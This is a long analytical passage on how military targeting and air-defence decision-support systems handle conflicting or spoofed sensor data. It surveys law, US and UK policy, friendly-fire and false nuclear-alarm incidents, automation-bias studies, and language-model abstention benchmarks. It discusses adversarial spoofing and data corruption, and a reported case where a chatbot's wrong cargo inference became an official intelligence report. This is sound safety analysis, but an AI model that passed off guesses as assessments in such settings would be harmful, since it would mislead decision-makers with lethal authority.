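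States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. Under a literal reading, any doubt would be enough, and hardly any attack in war would be lawful. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. It added that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their troops or preserve their military situation. France made a similar declaration about a commander's duties in 2001. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable to believe, given the information the attacker had, that the target was a combatant.

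None of these formulations gives a percentage, so a designer can't derive a confidence threshold from them. If the corrected probability that a building is a headquarters is 81 per cent, there is still about a one in five chance that it isn't. Some lawyers would call that substantial doubt, and others would ask what the attacker had done to reduce it. That question is more useful for spoofed data, because a percentage can look precise even when it depends on a guess about how often the source is false.

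More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. Non-parties include the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to say that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains no presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision moved closer to the treaty rule by telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

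The Protocol's rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land, so they don't fully cover a warship identifying an aircraft over the sea. The *San Remo Manual*, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare that experts published in 1994, contains a similar presumption for ships and aircraft that are exempt from attack, including civil airliners. An incoming missile has no protected status, so the legal difficulty arises only when the object might be something else.

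### What military policy asks for

US and UK policies both address deceptive inputs, but neither requires a decision-support system to abstain when its sources conflict. The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also covers software that identifies or prioritises targets within such a weapon, but it excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover a separate planning tool.

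The directive's closest equivalent to an abstention rule applies to engagements already under way. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The constraints could require certain sensors to agree, in which case the weapon would have to stop or refer the case to a person if they disagreed. But the directive doesn't require commanders or designers to include such a constraint.

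The Department of Defense requires designers of weapons that use AI to make them resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testing has to cover realistic conditions and adversaries who adapt, and operators must get transparent feedback on the system's status. The department lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. However, it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it rules out achieving the lowest risk "by never engaging targets". A weapon that an enemy could stop from engaging whenever they chose would meet neither the resilience requirement nor the mission's objectives.

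The directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment, but they must still meet the other requirements. The exemption covers only the department's approval process, so it doesn't determine what a weapon should do with an unidentified track.

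The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies directly to decision support, including software that recognises objects in surveillance data or develops courses of action. Development teams must demonstrate that an AI system behaves safely when inputs fall outside its "operational design domain", the conditions in which it is meant to work. They must also analyse how an adversary could use misleading inputs to produce wrong outputs.

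Safe behaviour can mean continuing to operate rather than abstaining. The Ministry of Defence tells teams to consider carefully how a system should fail where adversaries may push it outside its design conditions, and gives "fail safe" and "fail operational" as options. A targeting tool might fail safe by withholding a recommendation, while a missile warning system might fail operational by continuing to warn from radar alone. Teams have to make that choice for each system. They could also make agreement between independent sources a design condition, and would then have to show what the system does when the sources conflict.

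Two of the British recommendations, neither compulsory, would help with conflicting data. Where AI advises an operator, teams should identify alternative sources of information and their origins, which could reveal that three displays depend on one satellite receiver. Models should also provide measures of uncertainty that their users can understand. The ministry calls much of the document an "aiming point" because many of the tools needed to meet it are still in development. Teams may adapt requirements they can't meet if they assess and manage the added risk.

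The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged militaries to use decision-support systems to help people make legal judgments, not to replace them. Its recommendations don't bind states, and a system could follow them either by abstaining or by clearly showing that its sensors disagree.

The US requirements may soon change, because a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The article recommends clearer definitions, including for AI that plans and advises before anyone fires a weapon. It also notes that US diplomats said in 2016 that they had deliberately left the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances. An update could keep that flexibility and still require each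 system to have a stated response to conflicting sources, chosen separately for planned strikes and urgent defence.

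## Incidents in which people acted or held back on conflicting data

Real incidents offer a rough check on rules for abstaining. The rule tested here is to withhold the label if two sources disagree by more than their known errors allow. In the table, "none" in the last column means that no enemy caused the false picture, even if there was fighting nearby.

| Case | Was a conflict visible? | Response | Would the rule have withheld the label? | Adversary |
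|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 2003 | No | Fired | No | None |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | No, the reports agreed | Fired | Probably not | None |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Yes, but elsewhere in the strike group | Fired | Only if it compared displays across the group | None |
| North American alarm, 1979 | Yes, between displays and sensors | Held back | Yes, if it used data direct from the sensors | None |
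| North American alarms, 1980 | Yes, between displays | Held back | Yes | None |
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Partly | Held back | Probably not in the first minutes | None |
| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Not about identity | Held back | No | Iraqi aircraft |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Unclear | No interception | Unclear | Militia drone |

### A missing reply and a British jet

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. With about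 a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The radar classification and the missing reply had separate causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to include a jet descending to land. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The RAF board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during its mission.

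The data on the battery's display were consistent, though, so a rule that looks for contradictions would have found none. The software also used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a missile. When the crew saw the missile symbol and then noted that there was no reply, they may have counted the same evidence twice. A stricter rule that required positive confirmation from a second source would have withheld the "missile" label.

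The lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal was weak evidence that a track was an enemy missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If 1 per cent of the friendly flights had failed to reply, there would have been about 410 such flights, or about 45 for each of those missiles. Crews would have had to tell the aircraft from missiles almost entirely by flight profile, and the criteria for that were very broad.

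Other units had information that could have contradicted the label. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure in the Tornado's IFF would have disabled that mode too.

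Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew that fired could not have known that, and if the object had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them.

### Three posts that agreed

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays US Central Command's official summary. One battery reported a missile to a command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front reported a missile heading towards it. The reports made operators at all three posts "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

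A contradiction rule would probably not have helped, because the posts agreed. A trust estimate based on agreement would have made matters worse by raising confidence in the track. The three posts were much less independent than they seemed, because the two batteries used the same type of radar and classification software, and the centre had started from the first battery's report.

Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command, operators mistook the jet itself for a missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the track was false and that the Army later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. In his account, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that wasn't there and found the F/A-18 instead. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report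 Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* also cites interference, but the Army command it quotes said only that interference could have contributed.

*An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by Postol, suggests how one Patriot radar could interfere with another. If two similar radars track the same aircraft, a pulse from one can bounce off the aircraft and reach the other slightly after that radar's own echo. The receiving radar then calculates a second, false object farther away. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds would place it roughly 15 km beyond the aircraft, and in Postol's example its path resembles that of a short-range ballistic missile. Postol calls the idea a guess and gives no recordings from the incident to support it. If he is right, neighbouring batteries could create false missiles for each other, and their agreement would come from the same interference.

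After the Tornado incident, the Army had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley writes that on 2 April the officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Central Command's summary instead describes an order to launch two missiles. If Hawley's account is correct, the safeguard failed because returning the launchers to ready also authorised the software to fire. A safer design would have required a separate command to fire.

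After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the order effectively put the units out of action. It caused no known harm, but only because no more ballistic missiles came that the units needed to stop.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the friendly-fire rate as 18 per cent, or two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. The same two errors amount to one for every 20,500 coalition sorties. Both figures are correct, but a crew about to fire would want the first, while a pilot would want the second because it measures the risk per flight. Friendly flights outnumbered the missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare misclassification could account for a large share of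 the shots. The 18 per cent is also imprecise because it is based on only 11 engagements, which gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent.

Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but operator training didn't include this finding. Crews learned to trust the system, which encouraged automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

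### "Unknown" aboard USS *Gettysburg*

The crew of the US cruiser *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. They fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, believing the jets were anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had attacked the strike group that night. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other missed a second jet by one or two aircraft lengths.

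Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, into why the *Gettysburg* fired on two friendly jets. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. That evening it went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots at 11:25 p.m. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

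The IFF equipment was failing as well. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on symptoms that included out-of-date IFF data on the display and IFF data that didn't match tracks shared between ships. The people on watch didn't know the system wasn't working. The ship had also kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems.

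"Unknown" was a reasonable label given so little reliable data, but it did not protect the jets. If every friendly aircraft had landed, an unknown object approaching the carrier was probably hostile. A message such as "unknown, IFF not working" would have given the watch team a reason to question that conclusion. Withholding a label is safe only if operators don't read "unknown" as "probably hostile".

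Elsewhere in the strike group, the legal officer saw friendly tracks at 11:25 where others had identified a missile, and a voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire or hold fire for almost five minutes. Most of that delay can't have affected the outcome, because both missiles had left the ship by 11:26, but an immediate order might have prevented the second shot. TWZ reports that the ship's crew ignored or didn't hear other calls to cease fire.

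A rule that used only the *Gettysburg*'s own equipment might have found missing data but no contradiction. Comparing the ship's labels with the rest of the group's might have revealed a contradiction if the unreliable network had delivered the data in time. Investigators still held the commanding officer responsible because they judged his decision wrong given the information he had.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, too little pushback from others on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* adds that the crew relied too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary doesn't mention jamming or spoofing. A Navy officer told TWZ that other ships had the same IFF software problem, so agreement between two ships might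 not have been an independent check.

Much less is known about the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during Iranian attacks, and that all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in September that the US Congressional Research Service also lists the losses as friendly fire. None of these sources establishes what the shooter's sensors showed, so the case can't be used to test an abstention rule.

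### Three false nuclear alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, where someone had mistakenly fed data from a simulated attack into the live warning computers. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites, found that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

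The command posts' screens agreed because they all showed data from the same computers. A rule that compared only those screens would have raised confidence that the attack was real. Comparing them with reports taken directly from the sensors exposed the error immediately.

In June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and then about 200. NORAD's displays showed no attack, and the Pentagon's differed from both. NORAD regularly sent messages reporting zero missiles to test its communication links, and a faulty 46-cent computer chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The false warnings returned three days later, before engineers had traced the fault.

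A rule to abstain when data conflict would easily have applied in 1980, because the displays contradicted one another and the sensors. Bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started their engines while officers checked. These steps could be reversed and would have saved time in a real attack, but Soviet observers could have mistaken them for preparation to strike first.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the reports as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later traced the reports to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

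Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but in the first minutes this did not contradict the satellite warning, because missiles launched from the United States would still have been below the radars' horizon. Petrov later explained that he distrusted the new satellite system and expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also said that staff checking the satellite images could not see a missile. His judgment relied partly on a conflict between the satellite warning and his expectations. Much of this comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he also said he had been far from certain.

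### Confirmation by two types of sensor

Missile warning usually requires agreement between two sensors that detect different physical effects, a safeguard called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground-based radars detect echoes from the missile or its warheads later in the flight. Sunlight on clouds can trigger a false alarm from an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo that looks like a warhead.

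Requiring two types of sensor to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose each type falsely reports an attack once a year, for ten minutes at a time. If the errors are independent, the two false reports will overlap about once in 26,000 years. Two satellites of the same design would offer much less protection, because the same reflection could affect both.

The sensors also need separate routes to the people who make the decision, because an error in a shared computer centre could affect the data from every sensor. In 1979, the radars and satellites gave correct readings throughout, but the simulated data entered the system downstream of them.

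Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack delays the warning and makes a real attack easier to miss. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and an early-warning radar may detect it only in the second half of that time. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast may leave only a few minutes for both sensors to detect it. If each sensor detects a real attack 99 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both detect it 98 per cent of the time. An enemy could also destroy the radars first to prevent confirmation. The people receiving the warning need to know whether the radar scanned for the missile and found nothing, could not yet have detected it, or had stopped working.

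Confirmation from an independent sensor might have prevented the Patriot shootdowns. In the F/A-18 case, a second radar of the same type was not independent, but an infrared sensor might have shown that there was no ballistic missile. However, the crew that shot down the Tornado had only a minute to act, and their battery had no infrared sensor of its own.

### Two attacks that nobody stopped

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and its aircraft often attacked shipping in the Gulf. The *Stark*'s crew did not fire at the aircraft or the missiles.

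A US radar plane had tracked the aircraft that attacked the *Stark* and correctly reported it as Iraqi. The ship's own radar showed the aircraft approaching, and its electronic receiver picked up the aircraft's radar, including a signal that the radar had locked on to a target. The crew sent two radio warnings and got no reply. The ship's radars didn't detect the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one only seconds before it hit.

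The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, concluded that the rules of engagement allowed the ship to defend itself and that the captain and his watch team failed to recognise the threat and prepare for it in time. It did not attribute the delay to a misidentified aircraft or conflicting tracks. Iraqi aircraft had passed US ships many times without attacking, and the crew expected this one to do the same. The label "Iraqi aircraft" was correct, so there would have been no reason to withhold it under an abstention rule. A separate warning about the aircraft's approach and radar lock would have been more useful.

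Iraq may have attacked the *Stark* by mistake. It said its pilot believed the ship was inside the zone where Iraq attacked vessels trading with Iran, but US navigation records placed it outside. This disagreement did not affect the *Stark*'s failure to respond.

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40 other people. Officials at first told reporters that the defenders might have mistaken it for a US drone that was returning at about the same time. If so, a radar contact could have conflicted with a schedule that seemed to explain it.

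The following month, the *Washington Post* reported that a preliminary military assessment had found a different cause. The drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect, and the base had no weapon that could shoot it down. If the assessment is right, there was no track to label or leave unlabeled. Neither the first accounts nor the preliminary assessment amounts to a full investigation, so Tower 22 is not good evidence that doubt about the drone's identity delayed a response.

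### Why these cases give no error rate

These incidents are known mostly because people died or nearly started a nuclear war. There may be no investigation when a crew withholds fire from an unidentified aircraft and it lands safely. If a crew shoots down a real missile despite conflicting data, the records may show only a success. For example, public accounts of the nine Patriot engagements that hit or probably hit Iraqi missiles don't show whether any of the crews first had to resolve a conflict between sources.

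A set of incidents that includes only errors can be badly misleading. Suppose crews face 1,000 cases of conflicting data, fire in 100 of them and hold back in the other 900. Ten of the shots hit friendly aircraft, and a real attack gets through in nine of the cases where they hold back. The error rate is 10 per cent for firing and 1 per cent for holding back, but someone who read only the 19 accident reports might think the two choices were about equally risky.

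The nuclear alarms give some idea of how many incidents go unreported. In a 1980 report to the Senate, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks, and only a few of them became well known. The count includes no real attacks, so it can't show how often the same caution would have led officers to dismiss one.

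Investigators know how each incident ended, which can make a conflict in the data look more obvious than it was. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge at the Patriot command centre because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight bias, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

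## Passing the doubt to the person who decides

Deferring to a person helps only if that person is more likely to be right than the software. Suppose an aircraft's identity broadcast has failed its checks, and the probability that the aircraft is an airliner has fallen to 61 per cent. An officer who has only the same broadcast will be wrong about as often as the software, 39 per cent of the time. Now suppose she can also call the aircraft by radio, which the software couldn't do. If 90 per cent of real airliners and 10 per cent of other aircraft would answer convincingly, and she goes by the answer, she will be wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

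The person deciding also needs time to act on a deferral. If a radio call takes 30 seconds and she has to decide in 20, the deferral doesn't help her. She needs to know why the system deferred, because a radio call may settle a conflict over identity, while a hazy camera image may only need a closer look. She also needs the authority to wait, which she mostly lacks if her software approves a target automatically after a minute without a reply, or if she has to justify every delay but no approvals.

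Time may be the scarcest of these. ČT24, the Czech public news channel, relays a Financial Times report on Maven, software that the US military uses to find and track targets. In a series of exercises, 20 soldiers with Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A target came up for approval every 3.6 seconds, faster than the people checking them could manage. At that rate, 1,000 an hour, 20 soldiers who did nothing else could give each target 72 seconds of one soldier's time. If the system deferred one target in ten and each deferral took five minutes to check, checking deferrals would occupy more than eight of the 20 soldiers full time.

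### Automation bias

Even people who have enough time may not use it to question the machine. Automation bias can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to ignore a machine's advice even when it is good.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both automation bias and aversion to AI advice in a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with a decision aid, which the researchers described as either a person or an AI, and as more or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the description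 of the aid also affected the results.

These were members of the public, and soldiers may behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group judged AI more accurately and was less prone to automation bias. That is encouraging, but the result may not hold in a ship's operations room at night. The study also warns that senior leaders' decisions can lead a military to adopt a flawed system, even if no individual operator trusts it too much.

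*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, supports this. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts, such as medical students, on tasks unlike their own work. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten, not nine, so at least one of the counts is wrong. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them.

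The survey suggests that many of the online participants had no incentive to review the machine's advice properly. Military operators do have one, but it may not be enough. The Patriot crews in 2003 were trained and doing their own job, yet they still relied too heavily on the software. An officer with a few seconds for each target has little time to review the advice, even with an incentive to do so.

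### What to show when the system abstains

A system that withholds its label removes advice that people might follow too readily. But most research on deferral has assumed that people judge a case equally well whether or not they know a machine has passed it to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. People had to tell whether a photograph contained an animal, which is hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged.

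On the data the researchers used to design the system, individual volunteers were right 96.1 per cent of the time and the AI 97.2 per cent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the AI or a volunteer had given it would have raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent, so the two often made different mistakes. The real system deferred when the AI's score fell within a middle range, which the researchers set so that the system deferred about 1 per cent of photographs.

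They then showed participants 80 deferred photographs, 20 in each of four conditions: no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both. Participants' accuracy improved significantly when they saw only the message that the AI had deferred.

This supports hiding bad guesses, but perhaps not all guesses. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. Its predictions were therefore no better than a coin toss, and hiding them could only remove a distraction. A label with a real 80 per cent chance of being right might have helped. Spoofing strengthens the case for hiding the label, because an attacker may have chosen the input to produce a wrong label.

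Abstaining can also cause mistakes. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that sometimes withheld its prediction. Withholding partly offset the harm wrong predictions did to the accuracy of treatment decisions. But clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained made significantly more false-negative errors, missing something that was there.

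This may be because they took the abstention as a sign that there was little to find, whereas the watch team on USS *Gettysburg* may have taken "unknown" to mean hostile. A message that explains why the label is missing might discourage both interpretations.

### Three displays of the same conflict

Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a warship at 450 knots. Its transponder identifies it as an airliner 30 nautical miles away, but the radar shows an aircraft on the same bearing at 22.5 nautical miles. The table compares three ways to display this conflict.

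| Display | Text on the screen | What the officer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Airliner" | That there is any doubt |
| Label with confidence | "Airliner, 61 per cent" | Whether the evidence is thin or the sources conflict |
| Both readings | "Sources disagree. Transponder: airliner, 30 miles. Radar: aircraft, 22.5 miles" | Which source is right |

The bare label is quick to read but gives no reason to check anything. The confidence figure is better only if it allows for the chance of a false broadcast. Bhatt and colleagues, whose work Bondi and colleagues cite, also found that people don't always interpret uncertainty estimates reliably. A simple category such as "deferred" may be easier to understand for someone without statistical training.

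With both readings, the officer can look for an explanation. At 450 knots an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles in a minute, which is the gap between the two positions. If the last broadcast is a minute old, the two sources may agree. If it is two seconds old, the delay can't explain the gap, and she has good reason to call the aircraft or look for a second one. The display should therefore also show the age of each reading.

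This display takes longer to read, and too many such messages would hide the important ones. In the earlier example, 22 of 1,000 tracks failed a check. The software could mark most of them with a small symbol and show both readings only for tracks that are close enough to matter or that someone is about to make a decision about. The argument for showing both readings is plausible, but Bondi and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish it, because they did not test messages that give the reason for a deferral.

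### How a warning gets lost

The officer can see the conflict only if the warning reaches her screen. Suppose a harbour tracker sets a warning flag because a tanker's broadcast position has been off to the same side of its radar echo for twenty reports in a row. Each gap is still small enough for the software to match the reports to the same ship, so it merges them into one track. The track's stated uncertainty doesn't reflect those gaps, so without the flag, the track shows no sign of the conflict.

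The tracker then sends the track to a program that combines tracks from several sites. If the message has fields for position, speed, identity and confidence but none for a conflict, the program never receives the flag. A language model then turns the combined record into a sentence: "A tanker is approaching the harbour from the south-west at 12 knots." The sentence matches everything in the record. Better instructions to the language model would not help, because the conflict is no longer in its input.

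A flag can also reach the last step and be lost there, because it is one code among hundreds of fields and the model leaves it out for brevity. If each of four steps passes on 90 per cent of the warnings it receives, and the losses are independent, about a third of the warnings never reach the screen. Daitzman, in *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, a commentary on AI in targeting, warns that a language model can "make a guess look like an assessment". The danger is greater when earlier software has removed the signs that it was a guess.

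To keep warnings from being lost, designers can store the label and the warning in a single field, so that no program can read one without the other. They can also have the final display take warnings directly from the tracker and show them next to the written summary. To test the whole chain, they can insert 100 known conflicts at the start and count how many appear on the officer's screen. Testing each program separately could miss a lost warning, since every program may be meeting its specification.

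### Whether language models decline to answer

A language model could instead receive the separate sensor reports and detect the conflict without help. It would then have to recognise when the reports don't support an answer. AbstentionBench, a benchmark that researchers at Meta published in 2025, measures a similar ability. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated information or missing details. Some are mathematics problems from which the researchers removed a necessary fact.

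In a test of 20 language models, larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions helped but didn't solve the problem. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the figures may not describe current ones.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, who also worked on Rejectron, and his colleagues link hallucination to how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 90 per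 cent chance of being right, which is Chow's rule with d = 0.1.

OpenAI's figures from September 2025 suggest that models can learn to abstain more. On a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. A small version of GPT-5 got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 52 per cent. By answering about half as many questions, it made about two-thirds fewer errors and still gave nearly as many right answers.

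Neither set of results shows how well a language model handles conflicting radar and transponder reports. A missing fact leaves a visible gap in a mathematics problem, but two conflicting reports may each look complete, and a model can write a fluent answer from either. The results also don't show how often a model leaves a recorded conflict out of a summary. A designer would have to measure both with examples from the system's own data.

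### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

Fluent writing can obscure where a report came from, even when every sensor works correctly. In the CNN exclusive *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a document that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the document, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

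Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, which decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and found the error.

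The account relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN didn't specify the ship's destination either, though later articles name Iran.

The problem was lost provenance, meaning readers could no longer tell where a claim had come from. A chatbot's inference about the cargo became a finding and then an official report. None of these accounts mentions a false signal or a forged manifest, so this was not a case of spoofing. A test for conflicting sources might not have helped, because officers received one document with one conclusion. Copies can make the problem worse if a second analyst repeats the claim and another chatbot finds both documents, because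 one inference then looks like two sources that agree.

A short note beside the claim, stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo from the manifest without an inspection or a second source, might have prompted an earlier check. Officials caught the mistake before anyone boarded, and a boarding leaves time for a second look. An air-defence crew with a minute to decide would probably not have time for one.

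### The dispute over AI-assisted targeting

The incident became part of a wider argument about military use of AI. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays further comments from CNN's sources. US officials said that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. Several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said the technology put analysts under pressure to work faster.

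Two days before CNN's report, witnesses at a congressional hearing said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The figures from the Maven exercises support that concern, because a person who approves a target every few seconds is formally in charge but can't check much.

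Old data can be as dangerous as false data. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed 168 children, according to a United Nations count. ČT24 relays a Guardian report that Maven still treated the school as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards compound, although the two had separated around 2016. Early reports pointed to a different AI system, so the account may change again. If the Guardian report is right, several databases copied from the old record would have matched. A recent satellite image could have contradicted them, but the operator probably didn't check one, according to ČT24.

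Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that enemies will increasingly corrupt such data on purpose. In an extract carried by Homeland Security Newswire, they reason that a decision-support system becomes both more useful and more exposed as it takes in more data. Militaries therefore have an incentive to mix their own sensor reports with commercial and open-source information, which outsiders can alter more easily. AI also makes forged documents and synthetic images cheaper to produce in bulk. An attacker who only means to fool a targeting system may also corrupt data that civilians use, causing economic losses or escalation.

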